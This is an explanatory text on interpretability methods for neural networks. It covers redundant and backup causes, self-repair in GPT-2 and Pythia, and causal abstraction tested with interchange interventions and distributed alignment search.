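Mueller argues that the usual search, which intervenes on one node at a time, systematically misses redundant causes. In the standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so if we remove one throw at a time, the bottle still breaks and we conclude that neither rock made a difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

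This can happen in a network when two neurons feed a unit that saturates, meaning its output levels off as its input grows. Suppose neurons $A_1$ and $A_2$ both have activation 2, and $B = \tanh(A_1 + A_2)$, which levels off at 1.

| | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 2 | 2 | 0.999 |
| One ablated | 0 | 2 | 0.964 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either neuron alone lowers $B$ by 0.035, while ablating both lowers it by 0.999. A search that ablates one node at a time and keeps those with an effect of at least 0.1 would discard both neurons and leave $B$ with no causes. Denoising would keep both, since restoring either neuron raises $B$ by 0.964 when starting from the bottom row, where both are ablated.

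The neurons may represent different things. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms, both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors could have nearly identical effects.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When several nodes contribute to the same effect, their contributions often add up, and each can then be detected by itself. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since found some evidence of redundancy in GPT-2 small. They treated edges that denoising finds and noising misses as inputs to OR gates, in which any one input is enough. Removing a single such edge changed the output little, but this follows largely from the definition. A more informative result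 is that the edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable causes.

### Backups and self-repair

In a variant of the story that illustrates preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. The equivalent in a network is a backup node that has little effect until the main one fails. A search of the intact network misses the backup, and the main node looks less important than it is.

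In a well-documented case, backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for ablated name-mover heads. On indirect object identification, the right name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong one's. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three name-mover heads reduces this lead only to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

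McGrath and colleagues measured the same phenomenon, which they call the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time and recorded how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. At layer 23, these changes explained 92% of the variance in the response to ablation.

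The model compensated for the ablation in two ways. Some later attention layers contributed more, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. At layer 23 almost all the compensation came from the MLPs. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model was trained without it.

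Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything takes over when the main node is ablated. They think the compensating parts are counterweights that partly oppose the main node in the intact network, and that ablation removes what they were responding to. As the main node is weakened, a backup that switches on when the node fails should stay flat and then rise, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the weakening.

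They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. One or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons by graded amounts and measured 81 directions in later layers. Sixty-eight responded reliably and linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines predicted the responses to amounts not used in the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91.

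This is good evidence that much self-repair is gradual, but it covers one task and directions selected because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are more mixed. As a group, they were already contributing 0.57 logits before the ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them have about the same effect with or without the name-mover heads. Another's effect rises from 0.05 in the intact network to 0.31 when the name-movers are removed, and one more changes from hurting the answer to helping it.

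A counterweight belongs in the graph of the intact network, with a negative edge from the main node, while a truly dormant backup belongs only in a graph of the damaged network.

### Self-repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared self-repair in six Pythia models, again using indirect object identification. The models ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. In each model, they considered an ablation that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from the heads that retrieve the right name. In the smallest model, the rest of the network added back about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation removed. In the largest, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not recovered.

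Much of the difference comes from heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. They subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so an intervention can remove much less suppression in the largest.

The larger model still has backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their normal outputs in the 12-billion-parameter model, the damage grew by about 0.30 logits, even though the attention heads' net response was only 0.07. It took 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response in this model, but only one in the one-billion-parameter model. Redundancy therefore hides less of the damage in the larger model, but it involves more nodes and so is harder to represent in a small graph.

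The amount restored depends on more than model size. McGrath and colleagues' model restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored about a third in one of Gupta and colleagues' tests. The studies used different tasks, and one ablated whole layers while the other ablated selected heads, so neither gives a general estimate of redundancy in a model of that size.

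### When A affects B and B affects C

Mueller's other problem is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive along a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

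McGrath and colleagues' simple model of erasure shows the same thing in a network. Let $y = x + f(x)$, with $f(x) = -x$. Changing $x$ changes $f$, and changing $f$ alone changes $y$, but changing $x$ leaves $y$ at zero.

Some chains are transitive, such as one billiard ball hitting another that sinks a third. Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that guarantee this for a chain $A \to B \to C$. In one version, there must be values of the three variables such that:

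1. $A = a_1$ makes $B = b_1$, and $B = b_1$ makes $C = c_1$.
2. $A = a_2$ makes $B = b_2$, and the two together make $C = c_2$.
3. $c_1$ and $c_2$ are different.

The hiker example fails the last condition, because the hiker survives whether or not there is a boulder, and ducks only if there is one. Another sufficient set of conditions is that $A$ can bring about every value of $B$ and that every causal path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$. The example fails the path condition, because the boulder threatens the hiker's life directly as well as causing the hiker to duck.

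Neurons rarely meet either set of conditions. A neuron usually has many inputs, so no single one determines its value, and two neurons in different layers are connected by paths through each neuron in between. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but too coarse to interpret. So by default, an edge in a causal graph is a claim about only the two nodes it joins, and does not show that the first node affects the output.

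Keeping only the nodes with a large effect on the output removes those that explain how the graph's intermediate variables arise, but keeping every node with any local influence may make the graph too large to read.

### How a succession feature is built

Mueller demonstrates the problem in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had built a graph of learned features to explain how the model continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The graph combined a mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in the text with one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism relied on a succession feature in layer 3, which had no incoming edges, so the graph did not show how the model computes that feature.

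Mueller ran the same method again, using the activation of the succession feature as the output measure instead of the probability of the next token. The new graph contained a chain from features for specific numbers in the earliest layer, to features for sequences of numbers in any order, to features for increasing sequences. Another chain went from a feature active on all commas, to features active only on commas in lists of numbers, to features active on both the commas and the items of such lists.

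The chains suggest that the feature mainly tracks numerical succession rather than succession in general. They also show why the original graph missed these earlier features, which affect the succession feature but have too small an effect on the final prediction to pass the graph's threshold.

The retargeted graph also included features for citations of the form "[@12]", probably because the dataset contained many such citations. This is a single case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand.

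### Remedies

Retargeting helps with chains because a researcher can repeat it for any node whose origin is unclear. For redundant causes, Mueller recommends ablating a node where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. The node belongs in the graph if the ablation weakens the behaviour or the injection produces it. This extends noising and denoising to cases with no matched pair of inputs.

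Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, searching for edges that matter in either direction. With the same number of edges, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone. Removing the combined circuits from the network did more damage, which suggests that they left out fewer redundant paths.

Testing in both directions still misses some backups. The head whose effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 scores only about 0.12 with denoising, so it looks minor in both directions. Finding it requires ablating several nodes together, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

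Gong and colleagues avoid most of that search by starting from nodes that are already known. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, both in the intact network and with the known heads removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect increases. With the name-mover heads removed, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 40%, worse than chance. On a wider range of mechanisms, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but only weakly (an average correlation of 0.12).

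This approach suits preemption, where the main cause is visible and can serve as a starting point. It doesn't help with overdetermination if all the causes are hidden.

Ablating a set of heads can have a larger effect than ablating every head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered GPT-2 small's lead for the right name by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

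Varied data can separate nodes that look redundant on a narrow task. For instance, questions about rivers should activate the geography neuron in Mueller's example but not the political one. Varied data also helps exclude incidental nodes like the citation features. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow contrasts to explore a network and a wide range of prompts to confirm a circuit.

Mueller also proposes testing methods on toy models built to contain redundancy. Most existing toy models are unsuitable for this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between a node and the rest of the network in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs.

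### Objections

Mueller considers several other theories of causation but keeps the counterfactual one despite its problems. Theories based on regular association, for example, would count mere correlations as causes. Many of the alternatives exist because counterfactuals are hard to observe in fields like medicine, but researchers can test them directly in a neural network.

Mueller also argues against accepting a few missed nodes to keep the search manageable, because those nodes may not be a random sample. If networks represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will consistently underrepresent those kinds. This is plausible, but Mueller doesn't measure which kinds they might be.

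A third objection is that bottles either break or don't, while effects in a network come in degrees, so a redundant cause should still leave a trace. Mueller answers that A can have almost no effect on C even when A strongly affects B and B strongly affects C, and that researchers turn degrees back into yes or no when they apply a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda are more optimistic about backups, because if one restores 70% of an effect, the remaining 30% is usually large enough to detect. Gupta and colleagues' results show that this margin can disappear. In the three smallest Pythia models, a larger ablation of about 0.8 logits increased the right answer's lead.

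## Starting from a hypothesis: matching a causal model to the network

A researcher who suspects how a network does a task can write down the suspected algorithm and look for parts of the network that play the same roles. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", since the algorithm comes first and its location second. The steps are:

1. Write a high-level causal model.
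2. Make pairs of inputs that separate its variables from each other.
3. Choose the layers and token positions to examine.
4. At each one, look for the part of the activations that best plays the role of a variable.
5. Score the match on new pairs.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out an early version of this procedure, in which step 4 meant trying candidate locations one after another. Two years later, this search became a training problem.

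### A hypothesis about addition

Mueller and colleagues include two-digit addition in their benchmark, with the hypothesis that language models carry the one as children do at school. Call the digits of the two numbers $X_{10}X_1$ and $Y_{10}Y_1$. The causal model has one intermediate variable, the carry:

$$\text{carry} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X_1 + Y_1 \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

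The last digit of the answer is the last digit of $X_1 + Y_1$, and the digits before it are $X_{10} + Y_{10} + \text{carry}$.

For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, they add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 (the base input) but use the carry from 30 + 47 (the source), the ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer is 32.

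The experiment on the network runs in parallel. The researcher picks a location that might hold the carry, runs the network on "17+25=", and overwrites the activations at that location with those from "30+47=". This is an interchange intervention, the same operation as patching from another input. What is new is that the algorithm supplies an exact answer to compare with the network's, and other answers are informative too:

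| Network's answer | What the location seems to hold |
|---|---|
| 42 | Nothing that matters here |
| 32 | The carry |
| 37 | The sum of the ones digits (7 in place of 12) |
| 77 | The whole answer, or both numbers |

### Pairs that separate the variables

Half of the benchmark's pairs for this task are less informative and resemble 17 + 75 with 11 + 71 as the source. Both sums have the same tens digits and an answer ending in 2, so almost nothing but the carry changes, which makes side effects less likely. But swapping the carry turns 92 into 82, which is also the source's answer, so a location that holds the whole answer would pass the test too. The other half of the pairs are random, and for most of them, swapping the carry gives a different result from swapping the whole answer.

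In about half of the random pairs, the base and the source have the same carry, so the swap should not change the answer. These pairs count against a location where any swap disturbs the answer.

Multiple-choice questions need the same care. Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that the network first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the options in the base are labeled A, B, C and D, and the right one is D. In the source, the labels are E, Z, F and L, and the right option is the third, F. If a location in the network holds the position, copying its value from the source into the base should make the network answer C, the third letter in the base. If the location holds the letter, the network should answer F. If the source had also used the letters A to D, both hypotheses would have predicted C.

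The benchmark keeps only questions that the model answers correctly on both the base and the source, because a mismatch could otherwise come from an arithmetic error.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. Given the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the algorithm with $S$ from the source outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The network has to output 12 as well when its activations at $L$ come from the source. In general, for an algorithm $H$ and a network $N$,

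$$H_{S \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for every base } b \text{ and source } s,$$

where the subscript means that the variable or location takes the value it has on the source. If the same holds for the location that stores $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a more general definition. It starts from an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and says which activations of that group stand for which value. A leftover group contains the neurons that the algorithm ignores. The alignment yields two translations. One, $\tau$, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for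 every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the algorithm after the translated intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. In the addition example, we get the left side by overwriting the activations, letting the network finish, and reading its output as the number 32. We get the right side by reading the new activations as "carry = 0" and running the algorithm with the carry set to 0, which also gives 32.

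The researcher knows that these activations mean "carry = 0" because the algorithm has a carry of 0 on the input that produced them. This works only for activations that the network produces on some input, so the definition as applied here does not cover arbitrary values such as zero or an average. It also fails if two inputs produce identical activations at the location but have different carries. The location then cannot hold the carry, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

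Any such alignment simplifies the network in three ways: it ignores some neurons, treats a group of neurons as one variable, and treats many activation values as one value. An algorithm with a few edges can therefore be an exact abstraction of a network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the definition has several closely related versions, with no consensus about which suits which situation. They derive the main ones from a single consistency equation much like the one above, and propose a stricter version that requires the individual mechanisms to match as well as the results of interventions.

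### Computing the score by hand

The equation either holds or fails, and trained networks rarely satisfy it perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) turns it into a score, the share of pairs that match:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

$D$ is the set of pairs, $X$ is the variable, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Here are six pairs for the carry, with invented answers from the network:

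| Base | Source | Carry, base → source | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 | 1 → 0 | 32 | 32 | Yes |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 46 + 38 | 1 → 1 | 42 | 42 | Yes |
| 31 + 46 = 77 | 28 + 54 | 0 → 1 | 87 | 87 | Yes |
| 52 + 13 = 65 | 21 + 34 | 0 → 0 | 65 | 65 | Yes |
| 48 + 26 = 74 | 50 + 23 | 1 → 0 | 64 | 74 | No |
| 23 + 64 = 87 | 19 + 35 | 0 → 1 | 97 | 94 | No |

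The IIA is 4/6, or 0.67. An intervention that did nothing would score 2/6, because the carry stays the same in two of the pairs. On the four pairs where the carry changes, the score is only 0.5. In the fifth row, the error is that the swap had no effect. In the last row, the error is the output 94, which the network would give if the swap had copied the whole sum of the ones digits, 14, from the source.

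Two numbers from 10 to 99 give 8,100 possible inputs and about 66 million pairs of inputs, so researchers score a sample of the pairs. They also usually compare only the final answers, although the strict definition covers the algorithm's other variables.

If each input serves as its own source, IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy. A post from the Stanford AI Lab points out that, with different sources, a network can answer every question correctly and still score below 1 because it solves the task in some other way. A high score for the carry is evidence only about that variable, so the rest of the algorithm could still be wrong.

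The carry is hard to find in actual language models. Mueller and colleagues found faint signs of it in Llama-3.1-8B and only chance-level results in Gemma-2-2B, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. These models may have no carry variable, or they may encode it in a way that linear methods miss.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, also starts from a hypothesis but swaps in activations that should not change the output if the hypothesis is correct. To test the carry on 17 + 25, a researcher would replace the activations at the supposed location with those from 46 + 38, which also has a carry of 1, and expect the answer to remain 42. The method also replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs. If the network stores its carry somewhere else, these random activations overwrite it and performance drops. The score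 is the share of the original performance that remains.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, and never intervenes on it. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether the hypothesis has left out anything the network depends on, but not whether changing the carry from 1 to 0 turns 42 into 32.

### Learning the match

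All this assumes the researcher knows where to intervene. The Stanford post calls the number of possible alignments "astronomically large", since any set of neurons at any location is a candidate. Its writers had been using probes and attribution methods to narrow the choice. But even a complete search over sets of neurons can fail, because a variable may be spread over neurons that also represent something else.

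Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. The algorithm stores each input in its own variable and checks that both are 1. Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Setting the first variable to its source value should change the answer from false to true. Copying neuron $h_1$ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still false, because $h_2$ depends on $x_1$ as well.

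The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the two activations back by the same angle, the first coordinate is exactly $x_1$ and the second is $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then returning to the original axes gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer is true, as the algorithm requires. The network therefore represents both variables, each as a combination of the two neurons' activations.

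Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. The researcher fixes a layer, a token position and a number of coordinates $k$, and starts with a random orthogonal matrix $R$, which changes the axes while preserving lengths and angles. For each training pair:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen location.
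2. Multiply both by $R$ to express them along the new axes.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
4. Multiply by the transpose of $R$, which undoes the rotation.
5. Put the resulting vector $h^*$ into the run on the base, and let the later layers finish.
6. Adjust $R$ so that the algorithm's answer becomes more probable.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h^* = R^{\top}\big[(1 - M) \odot R h_b + M \odot R h_s\big],$$

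where $M$ is a list of $k$ ones followed by zeros and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Another way to write this is $h^* = h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$, where $P$ projects onto the subspace spanned by the first $k$ new axes. Everything outside that subspace keeps its value from the base.

The training objective is to minimize

$$\sum_{(b,s)} -\log p_N\big(H_{X \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big|\, b,\ h \leftarrow h^*\big),$$

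where $p_N$ is the probability that the network, with $h^*$ in place, assigns to the algorithm's answer. If the network gives "32" a probability of 0.2 in the addition example, the pair adds 1.61 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds 0.11. Only $R$ changes during training, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed.

If a causal model has several variables, each has its own block of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes another block for activity that has no effect on the behaviour. The right block size $k$ is not known in advance, so *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each of several sizes, keeps the best, and measures its accuracy on held-out interventions.

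### What the early experiments found

In their 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and output true if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. DAS found variables for the two checks with an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, using 8 of 16 dimensions. The best set of whole neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60. An alternative algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object until the end, scored about 0.5, no better than chance. These scores come from the training pairs, so they show how good a match exists more than how well it carries over to new inputs.

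The other experiment used BERT, an older language model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed variables were whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the first word implies the second. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00. But when the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace for "the first word implies the second", they found that part of this subspace encoded the first word itself, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace seems to store the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored 0.51, so that network does appear to represent equality itself.

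A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that a node's name describes its contents. Swapping the two words also swaps the relation between them, so every intervention that tests the hypothesis gives the predicted result. Only a test of another hypothesis, with "first word" as the variable, revealed the difference.

### Boundless DAS and the price-judging study

With 1,024 dimensions, a thorough search would need a separate training run for every $k$ from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. In place of ones and zeros, each coordinate $i$ gets a weight between 0 and 1:

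$$M_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right) \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The learned boundaries of the block are $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $\beta$ sets how blurred they are. With boundaries at 0 and 100 and $\beta = 10$, coordinate 90 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 110 has a weight of 0.27, so training can still shift the boundary gradually. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 makes these weights almost exactly 1 and 0. Training lowers $\beta$ step by step, and the final evaluation rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

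Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from 2023. Earlier work had applied causal abstraction only to small models fine-tuned for one task. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, for example between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four causal models that each solve the task perfectly, so one cannot tell from Alpaca's answers alone which of them it resembles.

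| Causal model | Variable to locate | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of limits | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

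For the left boundary, a typical intervention starts with a base prompt whose price, 3.50, is within those limits, so the answer is yes. It then copies in the variable's value from a prompt whose price is too low, which should switch the answer to no.

The researchers trained a rotation with 16.8 million parameters at each of seven layers for every token from the price to the end of the prompt. They trained each rotation three times and reported the best result. The two boundary models matched Alpaca far better than the others. A score of 0.70 is only 0.10 above what a random rotation achieves, while the left-boundary model's score is 0.40 above. The left-boundary score exceeds Alpaca's own accuracy because an intervention sometimes corrects a run that would have given a wrong answer.

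The best matches for the boundary variables were concentrated at a few locations. The checks seemed complete around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and appeared again later at the final token. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

The match also held on new prompts. A rotation trained on limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 on limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the score for both boundaries only to 0.83. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the score was still 0.71, and the match appeared in a similar pattern of locations. This suggests that Alpaca uses much the same mechanism when it fails.

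The evidence against the two losing models is weaker. Their variables depend only on the limits, which come before the price in the prompt, and the search began at the price. If Alpaca computed a midpoint at the earlier tokens and retrieved it from there, this search could have missed it. Wu and colleagues say that failing to find a structure doesn't prove its absence, because the variable may be non-linear and nobody can test a causal model they haven't thought of. They add that even a causal model with an IIA of 1 may not be the only correct abstraction.

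### What the route gives and what it requires

Starting from a hypothesis gives the graph's nodes readable names and gives each edge a precise prediction, such as 32 instead of 42, that anyone can test on new inputs. The supervision also helps locate variables. DAS, which uses it, was the most accurate method overall for this task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

However, the researcher needs a good guess at the algorithm. For addition or price limits, a few candidates are easy to think of, and linguistics and cognitive science offer others. For a task such as judging whether an essay is persuasive, it is hard to write down even one algorithm that gives the right answers. Even the right algorithm may score low because of the location tested or the input pairs used, and a sufficiently flexible search can give a wrong algorithm a high score.

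Preparing the input pairs also takes work, because someone has to compute the algorithm's answer for every swap and check that rival variables would give different answers. A template can generate thousands of suitable pairs for sums or prices, but natural text rarely contains them.

Boundless DAS removes the need to search over subspace sizes, but each location still needs its own training run. For every ten token positions, the Alpaca study needed 210 runs per hypothesis (seven layers, ten positions and three repetitions).

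A researcher who is free to retrain the network can avoid the search by choosing a location and training the network to pass the interchange interventions there. The Stanford post calls this interchange intervention training. The retrained network has a known causal structure, but that structure does not explain the original network.

DAS also leaves much of the computation graph unexplained. It may locate the carry in the residual stream at one layer, but it doesn't identify which heads and MLPs write it there or read it. Mueller and colleagues note that the output of DAS is not immediately usable for finding circuits.

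## When the match is poor, or too easy to obtain

A low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that a hypothesis is flawed but doesn't identify the flaw. A high IIA can be misleading, because a flexible enough search can make a wrong hypothesis fit.

### Sorting the inputs

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that the hypothesis is slightly off for every input, or that it is right for most inputs and useless for the rest. To tell these apart, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort the inputs into groups, which they call buckets:

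1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, using distributed alignment search (DAS) or by patching whole activations.
3. Swap the variable between every two inputs, in both directions. Link the two inputs if both swaps give the answer that the causal model predicts. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link.
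4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, either from properties that a person has labelled or from learned features.

In one example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R each compare two tokens of the input. They started from a deliberately incomplete causal model, whose only variable was the final answer. Using DAS, they found a partial match for this variable at one token position before the end, with an IIA of about 0.78.

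The inputs split into two buckets according to whether "P and Q" was true. We would expect this split if the location held only R. If "P and Q" is false for both inputs, the answer equals R, so swapping R swaps the answer. If "P and Q" is true for both, the answer is true whatever R is. The swap can therefore fail only between inputs from different buckets. If the comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, a location holding only R would score 0.81, close to the measured value. The causal model therefore needs "P and Q" as a separate variable, and a second round on that variable separated P from Q.

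Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, which slightly overstates the result. One of their classifiers used the truth values of P, Q and R as its inputs, so the researchers already had the right variables. The other used sparse autoencoder features and largely agreed with the first, but someone still has to work out what those features mean.

They also tested a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, on lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", each followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from there. When they patched the whole residual stream at the last token in layer 15, only 24% of the input pairs passed in both directions. The inputs where the hypothesis held were mostly questions about the first three statements or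 the last one. A classifier that used only the position of the statement selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. With sparse autoencoder features, the IIA rose to 98%.

The classifier is essential because anyone can raise an IIA by discarding the inputs that lowered it. A bucket is informative only if a rule for membership works on inputs that weren't used to form the bucket. The procedure also takes about 262,000 runs to swap every pair of the 512 prompts in this experiment in both directions.

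Even a bucket that passes this test can be trivial. In a third experiment, the variable was the language spoken in a city, and the IIA in Llama-3.1-8B was only 14.3%. The buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities each reached about 98%. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English", so an intervention with no effect would score just as well, and the 98% is not really evidence that the subspace represents English. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

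### Several causal models for one network

If a hypothesis holds for only some inputs, a different one may hold for the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger combine several simple causal models, each covering some of the inputs. On toy tasks in GPT-2 small, they found that the more inputs the combination explained, the less accurately it predicted the results of interventions. A researcher can therefore choose a required accuracy and report how many inputs the explanation covers at that level.

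The list task is a good candidate for this approach. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had already found that the position hypothesis fails in the middle of long lists. They added two mechanisms to the causal model: one retrieves the answer through the word it is paired with, and the other follows a direct pointer to the answer.

Each causal model added to a combination makes it easier to fit the results by chance, so combinations need testing on new inputs even more than single hypotheses do.

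### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS allows only rotations of the activation vector, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with arbitrary invertible maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
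- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own place and leave one neuron spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The carry example from the previous section shows roughly why this is possible. A network could add correctly without ever computing a carry. Its activations on 17 + 25 would still identify the input, so a non-linear map could translate them into a carry of 1 and a label for "17 + 25". Swapping in a carry of 0 gives a combination that no real input produces. Nothing constrains how the map translates this combination back into an activation, so it can produce one that makes the network output 32. The hypothesis that the network computes a carry then passes the test, even though the carry exists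 only in the map.

Sutter and colleagues then checked whether training can find such maps. They replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network and repeated the experiment in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. The match became much worse in the third layer with rotations but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network computes the variables. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

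The language-model tests used indirect object identification, with the order of the names as the proposed variable. Non-linear maps matched this variable perfectly in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also found matches in the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

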